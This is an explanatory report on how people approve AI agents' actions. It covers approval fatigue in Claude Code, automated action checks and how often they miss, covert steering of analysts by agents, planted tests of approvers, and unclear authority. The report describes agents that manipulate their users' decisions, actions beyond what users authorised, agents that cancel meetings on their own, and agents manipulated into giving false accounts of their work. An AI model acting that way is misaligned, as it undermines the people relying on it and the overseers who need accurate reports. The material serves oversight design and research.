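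The SAFR paper acknowledges a weakness in the envelope, which is that an attacker who manipulates an agent may get it to produce a false but consistent account of what it has done. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's traffic. He writes for Treblle, which sells software for making such records, but the advice is sound for the same reason that the shop's manager needs her own view of the disk.

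SAFR is not binding. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it is not regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or a prediction of future rules. Singapore's banks still can't treat agents as unregulated. PYMNTS reports that MAS told parliament on 5 August that the wider AI risk guidelines it was finalising would cover agents. Rajah & Tann Asia say that companies have already applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and work with clients. The examples that Fintech News Singapore lists come largely from companies that helped develop the framework, so they are better evidence that firms can build it than that it prevents bad actions.

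According to Fintech News Singapore, a company can install the checkpoint either by building the agent to produce an envelope before each action or by placing a gateway between an existing agent and the outside systems it calls. The gateway protects better against an agent that fails to declare an action, but it can check only the calls that pass through it. At the Cincinnati laboratory, a gateway could have blocked the download of the 107 components, but it would not have detected the agent overwriting the register, which happened on the agent's own computer.

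## How well people judge approval requests

A formally valid approval offers little protection if the approver accepts every request. One common cause is approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Much of the evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents may ask for permission dozens or even hundreds of times a day.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

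Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment run before the change. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

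Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The testers tended to miss the same commands as the automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If people and software made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. A tired person who reviews the same prompts as the software therefore catches very little that the software misses.

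In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but careful reviewers would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. The settings people choose are stronger evidence. At some point, 62% of users have turned off the permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

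Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. Plans arrive less often than commands and are easier to understand, so people may read them more carefully. But users can also reject a plan simply because they want the task done another way, and the rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right plans.

### How far these figures apply

Anthropic, which ran the study, sells the product and benefits when customers let the agent work longer without interruption. Its account of the experiment also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the automated check blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about an earlier version, reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from the company's own staff.

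The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, and they knew less than an owner would about what it might affect. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret, because Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest from the start.

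The biggest difference is that a tester saw a bare command in a stream of routine ones, while the shop's duty manager might get one request a month, with the reason, the alternatives and the effect of refusal set out for her. She will probably do better than 13.6%, even at 02:10. The study is a better guide to how she would do if the shop sent her 50 requests a night.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Flagged sessions are also not typical.

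Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on) themselves. It acknowledged in an earlier article that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. The study compares software with people who click through prompts, which a named approver should not do.

### When the agent argues for one option

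An approver can read everything and still be steered by it. Pistillo and colleagues cite *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by the Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin. In the trial, people chose their agent's covertly favoured option 86% of the time.

According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in working out causes from data. Fifty used Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent. Each analyst had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme or end it. This involved four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

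A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to concede if the evidence supported the other option. If the agent had no influence, the analysts would therefore have agreed with it about half the time, but they agreed in 86% of cases. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the range, from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity.

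Some analysts stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

Few of the analysts seem to have noticed the agent's influence. Mediafax reports that 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Just over half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who acknowledged its leading role.

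The agent's preference affected analysts' final recommendations less than their choices of method. When their agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts supported it, compared with 36% when the agent didn't. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the cooperative's existing threshold, a productivity gain of 3–4%, against which the analysts compared their results. A company can likewise set its criteria before any request arrives. For example, the shop could decide to stop taking orders whenever the disk will fill before the hosting company can enlarge it. This protects the company only partly, because an agent that influences how people measure something also influences whether the result meets the threshold.

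UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered a single task and that the researchers deliberately set the agents to favour one side, so an ordinary agent may have less influence. More importantly, both options were always reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 without one, although the second group had less experience on average. The result therefore shows that a person's agreement may carry little independent information, which is how an agent gains real authority, but not that people will approve something harmful.

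An earlier experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), did offer harmful options. People made financial and emotional decisions with the help of an AI agent, and those with a manipulative agent moved towards the harmful options significantly more often than those with a neutral one. The researchers had built the manipulative agent to behave that way, so it resembles an agent under an attacker's control more than it resembles the shop's night agent.

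Expertise does not reliably prevent such errors either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers with the aid. Six people is a very small group, but another study found the same weakness in estate agents, who relied on a manipulated asking price as heavily as students did and largely denied doing so.

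Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its automated check because the agent could otherwise talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the check performed worse when it could read those messages and the results of the agent's tools. A human approver needs to know the reason for a request, but the approval system could first show her the exact command and the independent facts, ask for a provisional answer, and only then display the agent's recommendation. The 60% figure suggests that she will often change her mind, and when she does, the shop will at least know that the agent's argument made the difference.

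### What a review is worth

Suppose an agent proposes an action that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1. Without a review, the expected result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

so the company would do better to leave the action alone, which gains and loses nothing. Now suppose that a review costs 2, that the reviewer passes every good action, and that she catches a fraction *c* of the bad ones. The expected result becomes

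0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − *c*) × 200 − 2 = 20*c* − 13

This is above zero only if *c* is greater than 0.65, so a reviewer who catches less than 65% of bad actions makes the company worse off than if it had banned the action.

| Share of bad actions caught | Expected result per action |
|---|---|
| 5% | −12.00 |
| 10% | −11.00 |
| 13.6% | −10.28 |
| 65% | 0 |
| 89% | +4.80 |

The rates of 5%, 13.6% and 89% come from Anthropic's experiment, and the table uses them only for illustration. Nobody has measured how well a finance director spots a bad refund. At 13.6%, the review is slightly better than no review, but the company still loses an average of 10.28 each time. At 5%, the review prevents a loss of 1 but costs 2, so even acting without a review would be cheaper.

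The danger is that the company allows the action because a person signs it off. Without the reviewer, the company would have seen that the action loses money on average and forbidden it. Real reviewers also refuse some good actions. If this reviewer refused 5% of the good actions, she would have to catch more than 67% of the bad ones.

The earlier rule for when an agent should ask assumed a reviewer who is always right. For a reviewer who isn't, the saving shrinks in proportion to *c*. Where the company would otherwise let the action run, a review is worth its cost only if

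(share of requests that are bad) × *c* × (loss from a bad action) > (cost of a review)

With a loss of 200 and a cost of 2, a perfect reviewer is worth having when more than 1% of requests are bad, but a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad requests is worth having only when more than about 7.4% are bad. The share of bad requests is seldom that high among routine requests. Reviewing them also tires the reviewer, which lowers *c* for the riskier requests where the share is high enough to justify review.

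### How to test an approver

The calculation depends on *c*, which a company can't work out from its approval log because the log doesn't show which approved requests were bad. To measure *c*, the company has to send the approver some requests that it already knows are bad.

Other industries test their staff with planted cases. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray screens. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the assessor knows but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind at AI companies for the people who review what automated monitors flag, although outside testers have planted faults to check the monitors themselves.

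Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest a version for AI agents at banks. From time to time, the company inserts a proposal that is materially wrong, and intercepts it so that it can't take effect. At the shop, it could work like this:

1. A member of staff who doesn't report to the finance director writes a faulty request, such as a $450 refund for an order that the shop has already refunded.
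2. The approval system sends it to the finance director with her ordinary requests. Nothing on her screen distinguishes it.
3. The payment system holds a hidden list of test requests and rejects them even if she approves.
4. After she answers, the approval system tells her that it was a test and points out the fault.

The faults should be about as hard to spot as real ones. An obvious fault, such as a refund of $45 million, would inflate her score and teach her nothing. The shop also shouldn't wake the duty manager with a false emergency, because that could delay a real request and would make her trust the next alert less. A drill she has agreed to in advance is a better way to test decisions at night.

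A few tests are weak evidence of how well an approver judges requests. An approver who catches 65% of bad requests has a 27% chance of catching three in a row, but only about a 5% chance of catching seven. Catching seven out of seven is therefore reasonable evidence that an approver does better than 65%, while three out of three would not be enough. A small company may need a year to collect enough results, or may have to pool them across several approvers.

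Planted requests also tend to overstate how well reviewers perform. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the true rate at which they catch unexpected faults may be lower. Some of that suspicion helps the shop if it lasts, because an approver who thinks any request might be a test has a reason to read them all.

Ordinary records can supplement the tests. Hsu and colleagues propose looking at how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. The request to stop the shop's orders is about 150 words long, which takes most people more than half a minute to read. If the manager approves it three seconds after opening it, she hasn't read it. A long delay is much weaker evidence that she has, because she may have put the phone down. An edit, such as changing the end time to 04:00, is good evidence of attention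 because people don't make one by reflex.

None of these rates should become a target. An approver who has to refuse 10% of requests can do so without reading them, and one who refuses everything will catch every planted fault. The shop should therefore also check a sample of her refusals to see how many stopped something useful.

Hsu and colleagues' draft sorts agents into levels of autonomy, one of which requires a person to approve every material action. If the logs consistently show that people approve requests reflexively, the company must classify the agent one level higher, as a system that does the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. Even if the settings still require approval, the company can no longer count it as a safeguard. The classification is still only a proposal, but it would be sensible for a firm to adopt this rule itself.

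### Fewer requests, and what screening can hide

Both the experiment and the calculation support sending people fewer requests. A company can do this by widening the standing delegation for harmless actions, grouping related steps into one plan that the approver judges as a whole, or having software screen actions first.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week and 10 of them are bad. If one person had to approve all 1,000 and caught 5% of the bad ones, she would probably find one at most. If software screened the actions first, with the 89% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment and the 0.4% false-alarm rate of the earlier version, it would flag about nine bad actions and four good ones. She would then read about 13 requests instead of 1,000, and should refuse about two thirds of them. The two rates come from different tests, so the example shows only the rough size of the benefit.

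The tenth bad action would run without anyone seeing it, and it may well be one that a person should have decided. In Anthropic's test, the earlier version of its check missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For instance, a user who asks Claude Code to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, but it is worrying that the check was much less reliable at judging whether anyone had authorised an action than at identifying what the action would do.

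Screening can also hide the actions it blocks. When auto mode stops something, Claude Code usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This reduces interruptions, but a manager may see only that her agent saved a confidential report in the right place, and never learn that it first tried to publish it. The shop should list blocked actions in a daily summary, because repeated attempts suggest that the agent's instructions or credentials need to change.

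At a large enough scale, people see very little of what agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. These reviews happen after the agents have acted, so they are not approvals, but the reviewer in such a process depends entirely on what the software selects. Anthropic has not tested the summarising and human review steps extensively.

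The shop can limit the risk by restricting what the screening software may decide. The software may block actions, and it may send a person actions that the agent would otherwise have taken alone. It may not clear an action that the rules forbid or reserve for a person. A request to delete the archive would then go to the finance director and the compliance officer however safe the software rated it. A $40 refund would reach a person only if something about it looked wrong.

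Someone should also check some of the actions the software clears. A random sample is a weak test when bad actions are rare. In the example above, about one cleared action in 900 is bad, so a weekly sample of 50 would include a bad one only about 5% of the time. The shop will find more bad actions if it concentrates on cleared actions that are large, unusual or hard to reverse, and adds a few random ones in case its idea of "unusual" is wrong.

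## How unclear authority delays a decision

Even a careful approver can't help if the request reaches her too late. At 02:10 the shop's agent asks to stop new orders, and it needs an answer by 02:55. Ten minutes should be enough if it's clear who decides, but otherwise the agent may still be looking for the right person when the database fills up.

### Where the time goes

The delay between a problem and the action that deals with it has six parts. The shop and the times in this table are invented.

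| Part | With clear authority | What unclear authority can add |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent reads the disk monitor and sees the problem: 5 minutes | Usually nothing |
| Finding the approver | The approval system looks up the duty manager: a few seconds | Calls to people who can't decide |
| Acknowledgement | She wakes up and opens the request: 5 minutes | Each recipient leaves it to another |
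| Understanding | She reads it and checks the disk monitor: 3 minutes | Each new person has to start again |
| Deciding | She approves: 2 minutes | Unnecessary approvals, or an argument about who decides |
| Executing | The ordering system checks the approval and stops new orders: a few seconds | Staff doubt that the order is valid and hold it back |

When it is clear who has authority, the manager decides about ten minutes after the agent asks. Unclear authority can lengthen almost every later step, because each person the agent contacts may have to wake up and read the request before realising that somebody else should decide.

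The approval system should record the acknowledgement and the decision separately, because a person can respond quickly and still take a long time to decide. The OpenAI training run, for example, continued long after a person began reviewing the warning.

### Looking for the right person

People who give agents long tasks often specify the result much more clearly than who may decide what along the way, as Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out. Suppose the shop has no register of decision rights, and the agent has only a list of staff phone numbers. Each contact takes 10 minutes and has a 25% chance of reaching someone entitled to decide. If a failed contact tells the agent nothing about whom to try next, it needs 1/0.25 = 4 contacts on average, and the expected time is

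4 × 10 = 40 minutes

With a known approver who answers, it is 10 minutes. The chance that the request is still undecided after five contacts is

0.75<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.24

so in 24% of cases the agent would still have no decision at 03:00, when the database fills up. The 02:55 deadline leaves time for only four full contacts, after which 32% of cases are undecided. The average of 40 minutes is within the deadline, but the shop would miss the deadline almost one time in three.

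The delay depends heavily on what the agent learns from each failed request. If the list has four names, only one person on it can decide, and the agent never asks anyone twice, the average delay falls to 25 minutes and the maximum is 40. If everyone on the list also knows who can decide and passes the request on, the average is 17.5 minutes and the maximum is 20. A shop without a register can therefore save a lot of time by telling all its staff who decides what.

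### Waiting, seeking cover and overruling

If the agent sends the request to all four people at once, it should reach the right person sooner, but each of them may leave it to the others, as the students did with the e-mail about the library. Two people can also wait for each other. The duty manager may think the finance director is deciding about the archive, while the finance director assumes the manager will stop the orders first. Neither has refused, so the approval system shows the requests as pending. The system can prevent this by telling each recipient which decision she has to make and whether anyone else has to act first.

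An approver who is unsure of her authority has a reason to ask for more approvals than the rules require. If the manager stops the orders and her boss later objects, she may get the blame for $900 of lost sales, but nobody is likely to blame her for asking first. If she asks two senior colleagues in turn and each takes 10 minutes, the decision takes 30 minutes instead of 10. If each has an 80% chance of answering at night, she will get both answers only 64% of the time.

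The shop's table of decision rights solves part of this problem by giving the duty manager sole authority to approve stopping the orders. She can phone an engineer for advice, but she doesn't have to wait for his agreement. The table won't help much if the company punishes managers for reasonable decisions that turn out badly, because they will keep seeking other people's agreement to protect themselves, even when they have the right to decide alone.

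People may also disagree about who can overrule whom. Suppose the sales director sees at 02:30 that the shop has stopped taking orders and tells the agent to resume them. If the agent follows the most recent instruction, he and the manager can keep reversing each other's decisions. The register should state which of them prevails, and whose decision stands until they have settled the disagreement.

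### A known but busy approver

A request can also wait a long time when everyone knows who decides, because the approver has too many others to deal with. In a simple queue, where requests arrive at random and the time needed for each varies, the average time from arrival to decision is

60 / (*m* − *r*) minutes

where *m* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and *r* is the number that arrive. A reviewer who can handle 12 an hour takes 10 minutes on average when 6 arrive, but 60 minutes when 11 arrive. Most of that hour is waiting, since the review itself still takes five minutes. If 12 or more arrive every hour, the backlog keeps growing.

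When a reviewer's load is heavy, a small reduction in requests shortens the wait considerably. Cutting arrivals from 11 to 9 an hour reduces the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to 20. With arrivals still at 11, a second reviewer who shares the queue and has the same decision right would reduce it to just over 6 minutes, provided each request goes to only one of them.

The remedy for unclear authority is a register and a rota, while the remedy for overload is fewer requests or more reviewers. Neither fewer requests nor more reviewers would have helped the shop at 02:10, when there was one request and no queue. But unclear authority can also cause overload. If the reviewer receives 6 requests an hour that are hers to decide and 5 that belong to colleagues, and she spends as long on each colleague's request before passing it on as she does on one of her own, each of her own takes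 an hour to get a decision instead of 10 minutes.

The approval log can help a company tell whether a decision is late because the approver is overloaded or because authority is unclear. Overload usually appears as a long wait before one person opens the request, and the wait gets longer at busy times. When authority is unclear, several people open the same request and pass it on, even when few requests are coming in.

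### Several agents and one person

The queue formula takes the arrival of requests as given, but agents can choose when to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that put their questions to the same person. Each agent has its own task and lacks one piece of information. For example, a purchasing agent may not know how long its manager is willing to wait for a delivery.

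In each period, an agent can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and do either while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than one without. In one example, the person is available half the time and a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. An agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person answers in 50% of cases. An agent with one unit of other work should ask immediately and do that work while it waits. The person answers during that time in half of cases. In the other half, the agent searches, and the person answers if the search fails, which brings the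 total to 75%. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they asked would wrongly prefer the second agent to search first.

Which question the person should answer first depends on the other tasks waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks. Task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. Only the person can answer task C. If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. No priority score calculated separately for each task can give the right order in both cases.

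An exact solution takes too long to calculate when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and adds up the resulting penalties. Suppose two agents can do nothing until the person answers, the person is available half the time, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. The task with the lower penalty should go second. It then waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2.

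Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. Its average cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task first, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once and then asking.

Another test of the shortcut used agents built on a language model, which had to choose suppliers while a script played the person. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the shortcut cost 11.2% less on average than a version that ignored how the agents delayed one another. This is weak evidence for the size of the saving, because each setting had only ten groups of tasks, with large differences between them. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two versions cost the same.

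The model covers missing information, not missing authority. An agent can find a delivery limit in old records, but it can't find permission to delete the archive there, because approval of an earlier deletion doesn't cover another one. A request for approval is therefore like task C. If only the person can answer any of the questions and the agents have no other work, it is best to start with the task whose delay does the most harm. An approver with several requests could use the same rule and handle the request to stop the orders before the one for a $450 refund. But Wang and colleagues assume that the agents know whom to ask and that the person's answers are always right.

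### The shoot-down order on 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks on the United States, documented a case in which it was much harder to establish who had the right to decide. Hijackers seized four airliners on the morning of 11 September 2001. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled civil air traffic, and NORAD, a military command, defended the airspace.

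Under the rules in force on September 11, 2001, a request for fighter jets had to pass from the air traffic controller through several managers to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters. The coordinator would then ask the Pentagon, which would seek approval from the Secretary of Defense's office and send orders through NORAD. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters for United 93, the fourth hijacked plane, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national command centre told them that people well above them had to decide and were working on it.

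Thirteen minutes later, the command centre told headquarters that "somebody" would have to make the decision, probably within ten minutes. The person at headquarters replied that "everybody just left the room". United 93 crashed at 10:03, after its passengers fought the hijackers. Nobody at headquarters had requested military help. The controllers were prepared to act but thought someone above them was handling the matter, even though the rules assigned the task to a particular official.

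With the first plane, however, Boston's controllers had skipped the official route and phoned NORAD's north-eastern sector directly, which gave it nine minutes' notice before the plane hit the World Trade Center. The military had no advance notice of the other three crashes.

The order to shoot down hijacked planes was also held up, at a later stage. Vice President Dick Cheney gave the authorisation between 10:10 and 10:15, and an aide described the decision as almost instant. The order didn't reach the sector controlling the fighters until 10:31. When an officer there read it out, controllers replied that the director of operations was saying no. The sector's officers were unsure what the order meant or how the pilots should act on it, and never passed it on to them. At 10:39 Cheney told the Secretary of Defense, wrongly, that the pilots had received it.

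Vice President Cheney's authority to order fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001 was open to question. Before that day, officials understood that such an order had to come from the president or the Secretary of Defense. Cheney said that the president had already agreed by phone. The 9/11 Commission found no document recording that call, but it also found that the records were incomplete. After an official suggested checking, Cheney called the president at 10:18 and had confirmation two minutes later. Meanwhile, other fighters took off from a base near Washington with permission to fire at the lead pilot's discretion. Their instructions had come through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command, and neither the president nor Cheney knew about them.

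Unclear authority was only one cause of the failure. The hijackers had switched off the signals that identified three of the planes, and false reports sent fighters after a plane that had already crashed. Equipment problems and missing phone numbers kept the FAA off the military's main conference call for its first 48 minutes. United 93 crashed before Cheney gave the order, so relaying it faster could not have affected that plane. The Commission estimates that if the passengers hadn't fought back, the plane would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, before the order reached the sector.

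Faster transmission would also have carried a risk, because clear authority gets an order to the pilots sooner even when the facts behind it are wrong. At about 10:30, the White House heard that another hijacked plane was only a few miles away, and Cheney again authorised fighters to attack. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its automated trading software malfunctioned. According to the US market regulator's order, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The old code on the eighth kept sending orders to the market without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

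From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but they didn't generally read such messages. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account but couldn't quickly find the source, because the account also held positions from elsewhere. The technology team then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers.

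The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. At that rate, a 10-minute call to the wrong person would have cost about $100 million.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. This is a kind of gap in authority, because an engineer without such guidance may hesitate to cut a broker off from the market. But the SEC's order doesn't establish that anyone waited for permission, or that staff disagreed about who could disconnect the system. It supports deciding in advance when to stop a system more strongly than it supports naming the person who stops it.

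Knight had other weaknesses that would have mattered even with a named approver. Nobody checked the technician's installation. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. An automatic limit could have stopped the trading before anyone worked out the cause. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested at trial.

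### Outside approval in software teams

DORA, a Google research programme on how companies develop and release software, surveyed people who build and run software for its *State of DevOps 2019* report. Respondents whose organisations required a senior manager or an outside board to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the group with the worst delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

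DORA found that respondents with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. A process is clear, in DORA's definition, if team members know every step from submission to acceptance and are confident of getting their usual changes through in good time.

According to DORA, extra approvals slow releases, so teams release changes in larger batches, which do more damage when they fail. The survey data fit that explanation, but DORA often describes correlations in the data as effects. DORA also observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If so, poor performance may lead to outside approval as well as result from it. Similarly, a clear process may be just one sign of a well-run company.

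Outside approval differs from unclear authority, because a board that meets every Thursday may have an undisputed right to decide and still keep a team waiting for a week. The finding about clear processes is therefore more relevant to the shop. Writing down who decides takes little effort, so it may be worthwhile even if the benefit is smaller than the survey suggests.

DORA favours review by a colleague over self-approval by programmers, with automatic limits on what a change can do. This is reasonable for software that a team can quickly restore to an earlier version, but it is a poor argument for letting a colleague on the night shift approve the deletion of the archive, which nobody could restore.

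### Measuring the delay for AI agents

There is very little direct evidence on how much unclear authority delays AI agents. The events of 2001 and 2012 involved people and older software, DORA surveyed software teams, and Wang and colleagues used simulations and a scripted person. No published study appears to have followed real agents' requests through a company and measured how much of the wait came from uncertainty about who could decide.

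Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks still need evidence on where human checks catch problems and where they add delay without reducing risk. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one kind of banking agent. That figure doesn't measure how long customers waited. Comparing companies would also be difficult because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, no published standard specifies how to state what a deployed agent is permitted to do.

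A company can still measure its own delays. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends tracking how long changes wait for approval from outside bodies and from reviewers closer to the work. The shop's approval system already has a clock, so it can record when each of the six parts ends. It should also count how many people received a request before someone with the authority to decide answered it.

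If only 25% of requests go to the right person first time, the shop needs to correct its register. If every request goes to the right person but answers still take an hour, the approver probably has too many requests, though she may also lack the facts or expertise to decide. The shop should report the share of requests that miss their deadline as well as the average time, since an average of 40 minutes can hide many late decisions. Real emergencies at night are rare, so the shop should also time its drills.

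## What an agent may do when no approver answers

A shop with an accurate register and a full rota will still have nights when the duty manager's phone is off and her deputy doesn't wake up. The agent can then keep waiting, try the deputy again or abandon the task. It may also be able to take a holding action, a reversible step that stops things from getting worse until a person can decide. Or it may have emergency authority, permission granted in advance to depart from a normal rule in a stated emergency, subject to later review.

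| Option | When it is suitable | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Delay costs little | Until 02:55 |
| Ask the deputy | The deputy already has the right to decide | From 02:20, after ten minutes without a reply |
| Take a holding action approved in advance | A reversible step keeps the choice open | Stop new orders at 02:55 |
| Use emergency authority | Whoever made the rule has allowed an exception for this emergency | Nobody has allowed one for the archive |
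| Abandon the task | The work can stop safely | No help, because the database would still fill up |

Waiting until 02:55 costs the shop almost nothing. The shop takes about $5 a minute in orders at that hour, so an agent that stopped orders at 02:25 instead would lose the shop about $150 in sales for no benefit.

On the first night this happens, the agent has no authority to stop orders, because its instructions don't mention them. Whoever gave the duty manager the right to stop orders can fix this by adding a clause to the delegation record:

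*If the disk monitor shows that the order database will be full within five minutes, and neither the duty manager nor the deputy has answered, the agent may stop new orders once. Only a member of staff may turn ordering on again.*

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this kind of instruction judgement written in advance. They compare it to an investor setting the prices at which a machine will later buy and sell shares. The investor is responsible for those trades. They also warn that a clause can omit something that turns out to matter. For example, if the shop has promised an online marketplace that it will accept orders around the clock, even a reversible stop could breach a contract.

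Unlike a holding action, which stays within the rules, emergency authority lets an agent do something the rules normally forbid. For example, the shop might forbid its agent to disconnect the payment system, but an emergency clause could allow it if refunds are going out at more than $500 a minute.

An agent can safely abandon a half-written report, but abandoning a half-finished transfer of customer records could leave some customers in neither database. Before stopping, the agent may have to return the records to their earlier state, which Tallam calls rollback. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend designing agents to keep some functions running when others fail. At the shop, customers could still browse the catalogue and ask for refunds while ordering was off.

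### Why silence can't authorise a deletion

An unanswered request is very weak evidence of what the approver would have decided. The finance director may be asleep, or the message may have gone to her old number. If silence counted as consent, anyone who wanted the archive deleted would only have to prevent her from answering. An attacker could block her phone, and an impatient colleague could send the request at 3 a.m. with a ten-minute deadline.

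The manager can reverse a mistaken stop when she wakes up, but nobody could restore the archive once it was deleted. The deletion request should therefore stay on hold until the finance director and the compliance officer have both answered, however long that takes.

Doing nothing can also cause permanent harm. Suppose an agent controls the pumps in a flooding warehouse and can save only one of two storerooms, so the owner will permanently lose some stock whatever it does. The owner can decide in advance which room to save if nobody answers. The agent's authority then comes from the owner's decision, and silence is only a condition for using it. The shop could make a similar decision about the archive if the finance director and the compliance officer agreed beforehand and the law allowed it. They haven't agreed, so the agent may not delete the archive even if the database is about to fill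 up.

### The Electric Elves

A simple time limit worked badly when researchers at the University of Southern California gave software agents to members of their own group. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves, which about ten people used heavily from June to December 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

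In the first version, each Friday agent learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether he was coming. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own.

This reduced the waiting but led to worse mistakes. When one user didn't answer in time, his Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned didn't factor in the nuisance to everyone else.

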